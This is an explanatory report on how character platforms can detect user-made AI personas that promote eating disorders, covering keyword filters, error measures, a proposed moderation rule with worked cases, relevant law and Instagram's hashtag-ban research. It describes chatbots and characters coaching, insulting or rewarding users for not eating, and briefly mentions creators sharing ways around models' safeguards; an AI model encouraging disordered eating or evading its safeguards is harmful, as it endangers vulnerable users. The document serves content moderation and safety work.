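# Moderating user-created AI characters when harmful designs evade keyword filters

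## Character platforms, eating-disorder communities and keyword filters

A character platform is a website or app where people write AI personas, called characters, and publish them for others to chat with. Character.AI and JanitorAI are two of the largest. Many characters come from films, anime and games, while others play a celebrity, a therapist or a trip planner. Some encourage eating disorders. Platforms commonly forbid this, and the simplest way to enforce the rule is a keyword filter, which blocks or hides any text containing a word on a list. Some creators evade the filter by leaving those words out of names and descriptions, much as Instagram users respelled hashtags after the company's 2012 bans. Moderators then have to find the characters another way.

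### What a creator writes, and who can read it

Creating a character takes no programming. According to Character.AI's guide for creators, *Character Book*, a user can make one in less than a minute by filling in a short form.

JanitorAI's help page *The Basics* lists the fields of a longer form. The creator uploads an image and chooses a name, which both appear on the card that other users browse. A bio introduces the character to users and may link to image galleries or the creator's own chat server, but the language model never receives it. The creator can add up to ten tags, preset or custom, that people use to search and filter. The personality box holds most of what the model works from: traits, appearance, backstory and sample dialogue. An optional scenario gives the setting and the character's relationship to the user. The greeting, or first message, opens every chat, and the model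 also receives it and tends to imitate its style.

Creating a character usually doesn't change the language model. When a user sends a message, the platform combines the creator's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, and the model uses it to write the character's next reply. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of young Character.AI users, describes a character's name, description, definition (Character.AI's counterpart to the personality box) and greeting as prompts. JanitorAI advises creators to keep the part of a character that the model must retain throughout a chat under 2,500 tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

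*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) reports that a profile page usually shows other users a description, tags and a chat count, while most platforms and characters hide the full personality definition. The platform's own staff can see more, because its servers must store every field to pass it to the model. A filter that checks only the public fields will pass a character with a bland bio and a harmful personality definition, and one that checks only the bio may also remove a character over words that don't affect its replies.

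Keyword filters often have little text to check. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected about three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025. A third of the characters had a long description (up to 500 typed characters), and 4% had a definition (up to 32,000). The crawler could read only what a page displayed, so the 4% may be too low. Even so, many characters seem to consist of a name, a subtitle and a greeting.

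Creators also decide who can find a character. DeleteMe's *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* explains that on Character.AI, anyone can find a public character, only people with the link can open an unlisted one, and only the creator can open a private one. Search filters therefore don't stop unlisted characters from circulating by link. Characters can also be saved as files. SillyTavern, a program that people run themselves with a model of their choice, has similar character fields, including a personality summary and a first message. Someone with a saved character can load it into such a program or share it after the platform has deleted the original.

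### How large the platforms are

Wei and colleagues ranked 16 platforms by monthly visits in 2025. Character.AI had more than 100 million and JanitorAI 102.8 million, followed by SpicyChat with 34.4 million, PolyBuzz with 19.1 million and Chub AI with 10.6 million. The smallest of the 16 had about half a million. One person can make many visits. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, most of them aged 24 or younger, according to figures that Lee and Joseph cite. When the company sold its app out of bankruptcy in December 2026, the deal covered 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Accounts may go unused for years, so comparing that total with the earlier count of monthly users doesn't show whether the platform grew.

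The number of characters matters more to a moderation team. Blake and colleagues put it at over 10 million on Character.AI, and JanitorAI counts more than 1.4 million public ones. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported in its 2026 *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that Character.AI had 16 moderators in September 2025, 11 of them contractors. That is about one moderator for every 600,000 characters. Chub AI and Nomi, a smaller companion app, had no dedicated safety staff.

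### Pro-eating-disorder communities

Pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED) content encourages disordered eating or helps to maintain it. Communities built around such content formed on websites and forums around 2000 and later spread to social networks. Members exchange images, mottoes and encouragement, and some see an eating disorder as an achievement or an identity.

The concern is medical because anorexia nervosa has one of the highest death rates of any psychiatric illness. Eating disorders often begin in adolescence, an age group that character platforms attract. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI, which barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. It is hard to establish how far pro-ED content causes illness, because people who are already ill are more likely to look for it. But platforms don't need to settle this before making a moderation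 rule, because content that prolongs an existing illness is also harmful. Conversation may add to the risk. Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026), in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots' advice could make eating disorders worse. A character can go further by playing a coach or a fellow sufferer.

Recovery communities make keyword filtering harder because a person describing a relapse and a person recommending one will both name the illness, the food and the body. Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, the policy for its social networks, bans the promotion of eating disorders but allows people to share experiences, raise awareness and seek support. JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm* draws a similar line for fiction. It permits serious stories about self-destructive behaviour but forbids eating disorders "framed as desirable,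 competitive, aesthetic, or inspirational", and a list of words cannot detect that framing.

### How a keyword filter works

A keyword filter compares text with a list of words. The program typically converts the text to lower case, splits it into words and looks each one up. If one matches, the program refuses the text, hides it, attaches a warning or sends it to a moderator. The method is fast and cheap to run, and anyone can see why it made a decision. On the chat service Discord, for example, the managers of a server can block listed words in members' names, and a user who tries one gets an error message and has to pick another name.

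A keyword filter that matches only whole words will miss a listed word inside a longer one. Matching the same letters anywhere fixes this, but then a ban on "diet" also blocks "dietitian", and with it a good deal of recovery content.

A character platform can apply a keyword filter when a creator submits a character, when a user searches, or when the user or the character sends a message. Filtering at submission keeps a harmful character from appearing if the filter reads the fields that contain the harmful text. Filtering searches makes the character harder to find but doesn't remove it. Only message filtering checks what the character writes in a chat, and it has to run on every message.

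Exact comparison misses misspellings. The usual measure of how much a misspelling differs from the original word is edit distance, the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, "thighgap", a tag in the Instagram posts of 2011–2014, has the variant "thyghgapp". The edit distance between them is 2, because the variant replaces the "i" with a "y" and adds a second "p".

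A program computes the distance by filling in a grid, with the letters of one word down the side and those of the other along the top. Each cell holds the distance between the parts of the two words read so far, which is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally above and to the left, with 1 added only if the two letters differ. The last cell holds the distance between the full words. Because the measure compares only spelling, a code word that doesn't resemble the banned term may be as far from it as any innocent word.

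### What platforms say they do

eSafety's report is the most detailed account of current practice. The regulator asked Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi how they protected children between July and September 2025, and it counted the encouragement of eating disorders as self-harm material. It published the companies' answers without testing them.

Nomi blocked certain keywords and descriptions when users created characters, but the aim was to stop characters that present as minors, and Nomi's users cannot share their characters. Character.AI's May 2026 privacy policy, as archived by the policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026), mentions tools that try to block some violating content before users can post it. Character.AI's community guidelines, which ConductAtlas also tracks, refer to automated moderation and human review. These descriptions are too general to show whether a character's hidden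 definition gets the same check as its name.

Chai told eSafety that it removed a character from its public feed and default search results when a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, flagged the character as unsuitable for children. So Chai did not depend on a list of words to decide which characters to hide.

The companies differed most in how they moderated chat messages. Character.AI ran classifiers on both users' messages and the models' replies, and it also used keyword blocklists on users' messages, except on its service for under-18s. It kept a list of terms about suicide and self-harm that triggered a referral to support, and it reported making such referrals for eating-disorder material. Nomi did not check users' messages for self-harm on half of its models, and Chub AI checked neither messages nor replies for it on any model. Chai preferred classifying a user's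 intent to flagging keywords, though it had no tools for checking users' messages on 22% of its models. Chai now states in its *Safety Center* that it scans every user message for self-harm content. A bill described by the California State Assembly would have chatbot operators identify users in crisis through "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone".

Chai was already screening new characters by their behaviour by 2023. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai ran thousands of logged conversations through each new character, sampled its replies and passed them to a safety classifier. If the classifier flagged the character as unsafe, Chai discarded it before release. A separate classifier checked the character's image. This design is sensible because it judges what the character writes rather than relying on its creator's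 description.

The evidence that it worked is weak, though. Lu and colleagues measured the platform's safety by the share of words in real conversations that appeared in a dictionary of unsafe terms. That share fell after major updates in 2022 and 2023. But a dictionary, like a keyword filter, misses harmful messages written in ordinary words, so a character that encouraged starvation in such words would barely have changed the share. Other services also check content before publication. On AI Dungeon, a text-adventure service, an AI rates each user-made scenario by age group, and creators who disagree can ask for a human review.

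### Measuring a filter's mistakes

eSafety also asked for the error rates of the companies' tools. Chub AI had none, and Nomi no longer recorded them. Chai answered only with "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI replied that it measured precision and recall, among other things. These are the standard measures, and an example with invented numbers shows how they work. Suppose that a filter checks 10,000 characters, of which 100 are harmful.

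| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 60 of 150, or 0.40. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags: 60 of 100, or 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 90 of 9,900, or about 0.9%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either of them is low:

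F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 1.00 = 0.48

Most of this filter's flags are wrong, even though its false positive rate is under 1%, because harmless characters far outnumber harmful ones. On a platform with 10 million characters, the same rates would produce 150,000 flags, 90,000 of them mistaken. Sixteen moderators would each have more than 9,000 flags to review.

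Recall is the hardest of these numbers to measure in practice because the missed characters are unflagged. A team has to review a random sample of unflagged characters to estimate how many the filter missed. In this example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about four of the 40 missed characters.

### Posts and characters

All of these measures treat an item as either harmful or harmless. That is reasonable for a post, because its content is fixed at publication and a moderator's decision holds for every later reader. A character, however, produces new content in every conversation. *Character Book* lists four influences on a reply: what the creator wrote, ratings from earlier chats, details users give about themselves, and the current conversation. It gives the example of a character built to play a word game, which may drop the game and follow along when the user changes the subject. A user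 can therefore steer a harmlessly designed character into producing pro-ED content, and a harmful character can seem innocuous to a moderator who asks it about something unrelated, such as the weather.

The University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads*, a summary of research on generative AI tools, also contrasts AI services with message boards. Message board moderators check what people upload, whereas an AI service has to judge both the instructions and the responses. There are far too many responses to read. In 2023, Chai's users held about two million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or about a billion words a day on one platform.

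## Deciding which characters break the rules

A moderation team has to decide which characters are harmful before it can calculate a filter's precision or recall. It therefore needs a written rule before it needs a better filter, and to write that rule it has to know what pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED) characters do.

### The characters that Graphika found

The most detailed description is in *Character Flaws*, which Graphika, a social-network analysis company, published in March 2025. Graphika's analysts searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for characters active at the end of January, choosing search terms to suit each platform and each kind of harm. They also collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums about chatbots and grouped them by meaning. For eating disorders and self-harm, they also used a map of X accounts that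 Graphika had found by searching for key terms and had grouped by whom they followed. The accounts' posts and links showed how people in the community made characters and what they wanted from them.

The eating-disorder characters differed mainly in how they treated the user. Some spoke as fellow sufferers, claimed to be doing whatever the user was doing, and responded with warmth and approval. Harsh coaches controlled and belittled users to push them towards more extreme behaviour. Other characters insulted the user's body on request, often posing as a pop star or a thin woman. Role-play partners worked disordered eating into a story. For example, one boyfriend character discouraged the user from eating as part of the romance, and some celebrity characters acted as coaches.

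A rule against cruelty would cover the coaches and the insulting characters but miss the companions, who are kind, while a rule against dangerous advice would miss characters that only insult.

The people who build these characters mostly knew each other already, from eating-disorder and self-harm communities on X, Tumblr and other networks. Graphika found that these communities took up character-building early. Members mainly discussed Character.AI and exchanged tips, and one Tumblr post explained in detail how to make a coach. Creators of sexual characters, by contrast, met through the technology, on 4chan, Discord and Reddit, where they shared ways to get around the models' safeguards. A team that watches only chatbot forums will therefore miss much of the discussion of pro-ED characters.

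Not every creator means harm. Members of these communities often say they joined to feel less alone, and Graphika thinks the characters probably meet the same need. Its analysts also easily got coach-style replies from general-purpose chatbots, so a platform that bans pro-ED characters removes only one source of such conversations.

### How common they are

Graphika counted more than 10,000 characters that sexualised minors, and no more than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters on any one platform. It gave no figure for eating disorders, and a keyword search could not have produced a reliable one. Searching for the name of an illness returns recovery companions along with harmful characters, and it misses characters that promote eating disorders but have harmless-looking descriptions. It also misses private and unlisted characters. Platforms may block searches for terms such as "eating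 disorder", which would return no results however many such characters exist. Even an accurate count must be divided by the total number of characters on the platform to give a rate.

The search did show that people use these characters. One coach had more than 3,000 chats, another had more than 5,000, and one insulting character had more than 15,000. The median character in Lee and Joseph's crawl had 373. But the most popular character in that crawl had 457 million chats, and 1.6% of characters accounted for over 80% of all use. A team that reviewed only the most popular characters would cover most conversations but could still miss every pro-ED character.

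Lee and Joseph sampled characters without searching for harmful terms. Their crawler began with creators featured on Character.AI's home page, moved on to the accounts those creators followed, and took up to five random characters from each person. From the three million pages, they analysed 2.1 million greetings in English. They concluded that most of the site appears to be fairly harmless fan fiction. This conclusion rests more on judgement than on a count, because the share of greetings they could tie to a known film, game, series or celebrity ranged from 25.5% on a strict test to 53.8% on a generous one. Other common themes were school romances, arranged marriages and therapists. In one group of greetings, someone catches the user self-harming and offers comfort.

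Lee and Joseph discuss no eating-disorder theme, but their method would have missed a rare one. The program sorted greetings into groups of at least 250, so 200 similar pro-eating-disorder greetings would not have formed their own group. The researchers also excluded greetings of more than 500 letters from this step, and they did not study any chats.

To learn how common pro-ED characters are, a platform would have to draw a large random sample and have people read each design in full. If reviewers read 1,000 random characters and found no pro-ED ones, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because the usual 95% upper limit when none are found is 3 divided by the sample size. On a platform with 10 million characters, that would be 30,000 pro-ED characters.

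### Why people create characters

A moderation rule also has to allow what most creators are doing. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.76 million Character.AI characters between April and August 2025. They coded 2,468 of them, 1,468 from among the most popular and 1,000 from a random sample, and read 2,078 Reddit posts by users. The two main purposes they identified were intimate role-play, in which the character is a partner or potential partner, and exploring a story or setting, often from an existing work. Some Reddit users also described characters as emotional support.

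Much of this fiction is dark:

| What the creator's text sets up | Most popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| An unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

A ban on cruel or controlling characters would remove about a fifth of the most popular ones, most of which presumably have nothing to do with food. Kieserman and colleagues read only what creators wrote, and they leave open whether a violent description always produces a violent character.

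They also confirmed that Character.AI applied a basic keyword filter for slurs and profanity when a user created a character. Yet they found a character described as a paedophile, and it was still on the platform several months after they reported it.

### A rule about what the character does to the user

A rule that fits this evidence would ignore the subject and the tone, and look at what the character does to the person chatting with it. It could read:

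> A character breaks this rule if it encourages, teaches or rewards disordered eating in the user, pressures the user into it, joins in it with the user, or discourages the user from eating or getting help. Moderators may rely on any field of the design or on the character's replies. A character does not break this rule merely because it mentions an eating disorder, has one or has recovered from one.

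The list of verbs is long because the characters work in different ways. A companion encourages and joins in, a coach teaches and applies pressure, and a romantic partner rewards the user with affection. The words about getting help cover characters that discourage users from seeking it. *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), a commentary by a psychiatrist and a student, reports that pro-anorexia characters on Character.AI discouraged users from seeking professional help. "Disordered eating" needs a definition that moderators can apply without clinical training. The team could agree on a list of behaviours with eating-disorder specialists and keep it in its internal guidance, since a public list might serve as instructions.

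The rule applies to fiction too, because a fictional coach who tells "you" not to eat is also telling the user not to eat. On a character platform, the user is usually in the story, addressed as "you" and often in a weak position, whereas the reader of a novel watches one character bully another. Lee and Joseph report that two annotators compared users with the other figures in a sample of greetings and judged the user less powerful in 42.8% of their answers and more powerful in only 16.8%.

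The test leaves out the creator's motive because moderators can rarely establish it, and because a companion built by someone who is lonely and suffering can do the same harm as one built out of malice. Motive matters more when the team decides whether to penalise the account.

### Five invented cases

The fields named here are those of JanitorAI's form.

| Character | Field that decides the case | Decision |
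|---|---|---|
| Recovery companion | Personality box: its response when the user reports a lapse | Allow |
| A novel's character who has anorexia | Scenario and greeting: the part that the user plays | Allow, unless the user's part is to join in |
| Fitness coach | Personality box: its response when the user is ill or wants to go too far | Allow, unless it urges the user on |
| Harsh "discipline" coach | Personality box: what the discipline concerns | Remove if it concerns eating |
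| Romantic partner who discourages eating | Greeting and sample dialogue: what earns the partner's affection | Remove |

The recovery companion's name, tags and bio all mention an eating disorder, so a keyword filter would probably flag it. But in the personality box, its creator has instructed the model to respond to a lapse with sympathy and suggest talking to someone the user trusts. The character is easy to approve on its design alone, but the model may not follow the instructions. The commentary in Psychiatric Times describes Tessa, a support chatbot that the American charity NEDA withdrew in 2023 because it gave advice that could worsen users' eating disorders. It also cites a ten-day study in which 26 patients used a chatbot made for people with eating disorders. Many of its replies were inappropriate or wrong, and none of the patients questioned the mistakes.

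If a recovery companion fails in this way, moderators should take it down until someone fixes it. People disagree about whether the creator is to blame. On Reddit, some users blamed the platform for unwanted replies, others blamed the creator, and others blamed the person chatting. Some creators wrote disclaimers into their characters' greetings.

Many user-created characters come from existing works, so moderators will often review one taken from a novel. Suppose the character is a teenager in hospital with an eating disorder, and the scenario makes the user her sister. This character doesn't break the rule, because her illness is part of the story and nobody invites the user to share it. If the greeting instead makes the user a friend who has promised to stop eating too, the character breaks the rule, even if the rest of the design copies the book.

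In the disputed version, which lies between these two, the character describes her own behaviour admiringly but asks nothing of the user. Graphika found that some self-harm characters similarly opened by talking about their own self-harm without immediately encouraging the user to do the same. JanitorAI's ban on presenting eating disorders as desirable would probably cover the disputed version, but the rule above would not unless the character's replies went further. Moderators should therefore test such a character in conversation before deciding.

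**The fitness coach.** This is the hardest of the five, because characters with the same bio can give ordinary diet plans or dangerous ones. According to the commentary in Psychiatric Times, pro-anorexia characters often pose as wellness or weight-loss coaches. The useful evidence is how the creator has told the model to respond when, for example, the user feels faint, mentions a past eating disorder or asks for a harsher plan. A coach breaks the rule if its instructions are to dismiss such signs as weakness, but not if it stops or suggests a doctor.

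Many designs will have no instructions about this. Some clinicians would keep all weight-loss coach characters away from teenagers, while many adults would find that absurd. The rule doesn't settle this disagreement, and a platform may reasonably restrict such characters by age without calling them pro-eating-disorder.

The "discipline" coach's name and bio don't mention food. The bio describes a strict character who accepts no excuses, which would suit one that nags people about homework. Moderators keep the character if the sample dialogue is about homework and remove it if the coach shames the user for eating.

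A user's informed consent is a weaker defense for creators here than in most role-play, because the illness itself can lead people to seek out the pressure. Some cases are still disputed, such as an adult athlete who wants a stern character to enforce a dietitian's meal plan. That plan is meant to keep the athlete fed, so the rule allows the character as long as it presses the athlete to follow the plan rather than eat less.

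**The romantic partner.** Thousands of other characters are also jealous and controlling. This one takes the user's plate away in its greeting, and in the sample dialogue it becomes affectionate again once the user agrees not to eat. Under the rule, moderators remove the character because it rewards the user for not eating, and they leave other possessive boyfriends alone.

Some stories about controlling partners are meant to help people recognise abuse or practise leaving. One Reddit user quoted by Kieserman and colleagues replayed situations that had triggered past mental health episodes and considered this an important part of recovery. A scenario deserves a second reviewer if the user can refuse and the story presents the partner's behaviour as abuse. The second reviewer may still reject it, because the model has to voice the partner convincingly and no creator can guarantee how the story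 will go.

### The objection that such rules police bodies

Gerrard's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* criticizes earlier rules of this kind, which Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr issued in 2012 after the Huffington Post exposed pro-ED content on social media. The companies said they would separate accounts and posts that promote eating disorders from those that offer support or build community. Gerrard argues that the companies misunderstood these communities when they drew this distinction. People have used the label "pro" to reject a medical view of their condition, resist stigma, support others or find people like themselves. In her account, only a minority use it to encourage harm. A platform that treats the label as promotion will therefore silence many sufferers who do not encourage harm.

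Gerrard also criticizes Pinterest's guidance on images of bodies. Pinterest's example of an acceptable image was a slim woman with a caption about healthy meals. Gerrard asks how moderators would judge the image without the caption, how thin a body must be before they decide a picture promotes eating disorders, and whether they would judge a man's body the same way. Pinterest's recommendation software mixed fitness advice and warning signs of anorexia with posts urging people not to eat, and the platform's guidelines gave moderators little help in telling these apart.

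The rule above avoids part of this criticism because it gives moderators no reason to judge how thin a character looks in its image and doesn't treat any label as proof. A creator can build a character who is ill, angry at doctors and uninterested in recovery, as long as the character doesn't draw the user in.

Characters also differ from most of the posts that Gerrard defends. A sufferer's post is their own speech, so deleting it silences them, whereas a harsh coach character is a service that its creator offers to strangers. Gerrard names agreements between users to post cruel comments to one another as one practice that straightforwardly promotes eating disorders. An insulting character automates this practice, with no other person there to notice that the user is in danger and stop.

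Some advocates for people with eating disorders want platforms to act. The British charity Beat campaigned for the Online Safety Act to protect people with eating disorders. It warns that content encouraging eating-disorder behaviours can worsen an existing illness or contribute to a new one in someone vulnerable. Graphika also found disagreement within the communities about the use of insults.

The objection still largely applies to removing companions. A lonely person who loses a companion character loses something that felt like support, and moderated users have described similar losses in interviews. The rule removes these characters anyway because a companion that approves of every missed meal helps to keep its user ill. Gerrard accepts that moderation is sometimes necessary, but she asks platforms to explain how they define promotion and how moderators apply the definition. Platforms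 could partly do this by publishing worked cases like the five above while withholding the list of behaviours.

### What the law requires

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 draws a similar line. It restricts content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder or behaviours associated with one, but not content that merely mentions the illness. Platforms must keep children from encountering the restricted content, as they must with pornography and content that encourages suicide. Because this duty concerns only children, it doesn't require platforms to remove pro-ED characters from adults' view. Moderators can consult Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children*, issued under the Act.

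The Act covers character platforms where users can create chatbots and make them available to others, according to Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). Any text, image or video that such a chatbot produces counts as user-generated content, so a platform's duties extend to what a shared character writes in a chat, and checking the profile alone will not meet them. Providers must assess the risk of harm, take proportionate steps to reduce it and make reporting easy. Ofcom's draft codes at the time also called for well-trained moderators and, on platforms that allow the most harmful kinds of content, highly effective age checks. Companies that fail in their duties can be fined.

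According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act does not apply to a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, searches no more than one website or database and cannot generate pornography. A saved character that someone runs alone on a home computer would probably fall outside the Act. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on extending duties about illegal content to more chatbots (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Extending those duties would not automatically cover pro-ED material, which the Act regulates as harmful to children.

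The United States had no federal chatbot law as of August 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS). New York and California passed laws in 2025, and 16 more states had done so by the end of July 2026. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. For minors, it also requires reminders that the chatbot is not human, prompts every three hours to take a break, and a bar on sexually explicit material. JCOTS's summary of the law does not mention eating disorders, so it is unclear whether they count as self-harm in California. Australia's eSafety treated encouraging eating disorders as encouraging self-harm.

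Washington's law is more explicit. HB 2225 became law on 24 March 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Washington House Bill 2225*), and its duties begin on 1 January 2027 (PolicyRisk, *Washington HB 2225*). Operators must have reasonable methods for identifying users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, "including eating disorders", and must refer them to crisis services (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). Oregon also passed a companion chatbot law in 2026, but MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* singles out Washington's for covering eating disorders.

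The law imposes a weaker duty over what a chatbot writes. As introduced in the Washington State Legislature, the bill would have required operators to prevent content that encourages or describes self-harm. The enacted version requires reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. It also defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, so a lawyer could argue that an operator must notice a user's eating disorder but need not stop a character from encouraging it. A platform that applies the rule above to every character would not need that argument.

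## Expecting new spellings after a word is banned

A team that blocks words common in the names and tags of pro-ED characters should expect some creators to respell them. The fullest record of such respelling comes from Instagram, which restricted a set of pro-ED hashtags in April 2012. Researchers later collected posts spanning more than a year before that date and more than two years after it.

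### The tags that Instagram restricted

Instagram restricted the tags in two ways. It banned some from search, so people could still add them to posts, but searches for them returned nothing. It left others searchable but added a warning about graphic content and links to sources of help. "Thighgap" was among the banned tags, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, Georgia Tech's press release about the research.

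In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied about 2.4 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014. They used search patterns and hand-checking to find 672 variants of 17 root tags, eight of them banned and nine under a warning. That is an average of about 40 variants per root, but Georgia Tech counts 107 for "thighgap" alone.

The variants also became less like the original words over time. "Anarexia" differs from "anorexia" by one letter, and "anarexyia" has an edit distance of 2. Other variants had distances of 3, 4 or more.

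The two kinds of restriction had different sequels:

| | Eight banned tags | Nine tags with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| What a search returned | Nothing | A warning, with the posts still available |
| Change in use of the root tags | Down 13–78%, mean 52% | Up 9–37%, mean 22% |
| Variant posts for each root post | About 4.8 | About 0.2 |

The paper's introduction describes the 22% rise differently, but the results section gives it as the rise in root tags under a warning.

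The bans reduced the use of the banned words, steeply for some tags. But Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with variants drew about 30% more likes and 15% more comments than posts with root tags. The other tags on the posts with variants also referred more often to self-harm. On a first reading, Instagram seems to have pushed people from one set of tags to a more active and more dangerous one.

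### What the post counts can bear

The last row of the table comes from a count of posts under each root tag and its variants. For the eight banned tags, the variants have about 594,000 posts and the roots about 124,000, a ratio of 4.8. For the nine tags with warnings, the variants have only about a fifth as many posts as the roots. The first ratio is about 24 times the second, but that doesn't necessarily mean people respelled banned words 24 times as readily as words under a warning.

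That conclusion would be wrong, partly because the ratio divides by the number of root posts, which a ban reduces. Suppose a tag has 100 root posts and 100 variant posts a week. If a ban cuts the root posts by 52% and nobody writes any extra variants, the ratio still rises from 1 to about 2.1.

The team's collection method also inflates the ratio. Because the team could not query banned tags directly, its data could include posts whose only pro-ED tag was an unbanned variant it searched for, but not posts whose only pro-ED tag was banned.

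One very large family of tags accounts for over half of the variant posts in the banned group. Its root is a name the community uses for itself, with no mention of food, weight or illness, and its most common variant just adds a number. Without this family, the ratio drops from 4.8 to about 2.3, which is still well above the ratio for tags with warnings.

It isn't clear that the numbered tag was a way around a ban. BuzzFeed News' *Inside The Secret World Of Teen Suicide Hashtags* reports that a search for it brought up a message about support with suicide or self-harm, while a search for another pro-ED tag returned nothing. So by the time of that search, at least, Instagram knew about the numbered tag.

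Many of the other variants aren't misspellings. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same posts and listed the three most common variants at each edit distance. At distance 1 the list includes "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", which are ordinary English. Other variants are the name of an illness in a foreign language, and a Polish speaker who tags a post in Polish isn't evading the company's word list.

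These ordinary forms could greatly affect the totals. About 41% of all posts in the dataset contained a variant at distance 1, compared with 2% at distance 2 and about 10% at each of distances 3 and 4. The most common variant at distances 3 and 4 is the numbered tag, with or without an underscore. So the study's most quoted finding, the drift towards deeper misspelling, could be due in large part to the growing popularity of a single tag that isn't a misspelling. Real misspellings such as "thygap" also appeared at those distances, but the published counts don't separate them from the tag.

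### Why this does not prove that bans backfire

Georgia Tech said in the headline of its press release that banning words makes the problem worse, and in the text it credited the new spellings with "driving up participation and support" by as much as 30%. Both claims are causal. A ban backfires only if the pro-ED community ends up larger or more harmful than it would have been without the ban, and the 2016 study had no comparison group of similar users who were not subject to the ban.

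An influx of users could have caused the 22% rise in the use of tags with warnings, whatever effect the warnings had. Instagram grew from 1 million to 15 million users in 2011, according to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health & Human Rights* adds that many pro-ED users moved to Instagram after Tumblr and Pinterest banned pro-ED content.

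Some people surely switched from banned spellings to new ones, but few people in the data used both root tags and variants. That fits better with two largely separate groups, and the group using variants may have included many people who joined after the ban. The press release gives a different impression by quoting Chancellor as saying that people stopped using the banned terms but "gamed the system to stay in touch", which suggests that the same people switched spellings.

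If the groups were separate, people who posted variants may have received more likes simply because they had more followers, or friendlier ones. Stewart and colleagues controlled for each member's usual popularity, the number of tags on the post and other features. The mere presence of a variant then made no significant difference to likes or comments. Likes did rise with edit distance, but the coefficient, taken at face value, amounts to about 1% more likes for each additional edit. A variant four edits from its root would gain about 5%, far less than the original 30%. Most of the original difference therefore seems to reflect who was posting and how they tagged, and only a small part reflects spelling.

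The finding about self-harm has a similar weakness, because the large family of tags is itself connected with self-harm. *Secret Society 123* (Moreno, Ton and colleagues, 2016), a study of self-harm hashtags, is named after that family. An Egypt Independent news report on the study lists the tag among the ambiguous ones that people used for cutting and burning. If over half of the variant posts in the banned group carry such a tag, references to self-harm will be more common among their other tags, even if people who misspelled "anorexia" never mentioned it. A recount without this family would show how much of the difference remains.

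There is better evidence that the restrictions led people to respell tags. Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted pro-ED tags, using 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained a root tag or a variant. Only 15.0% of the tweets contained a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. After April 2012, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. Nearly all of Twitter's variants were also close to the root spelling, with only 23 tweets containing one at an edit distance greater than 1.

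This comparison is the closest the research comes to a control group, but it is a rough one. The list of variants came from Instagram, so the count would have missed any spellings used only on Twitter. Banned tags were also hard to query on Instagram, which exaggerates the gap between 15.0% and 51.9%, and the two services attracted somewhat different people. The timing is harder to explain by these limitations, though, and a moderation team should assume that banning a word will produce new spellings of it.

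### Bans compared with warnings

Tags that were given warnings instead of bans produced far fewer variants per root post, probably because people had less reason to respell a word that still worked in search. But use of the tags with warnings went up, which is a poor result if the aim is to reduce pro-ED content.

The comparison is also unfair to bans, because Instagram did not assign the two treatments at random. BuzzFeed News reports that Instagram made tags that promoted self-harm unsearchable and put warnings on tags that people associated with self-harm but that did not necessarily promote it. The banned tags presumably had more committed users, who would have tried harder to keep in touch under any restriction. To separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the tag, Instagram would have had to ban some of the ambiguous tags and put warnings on some that openly promoted self-harm.

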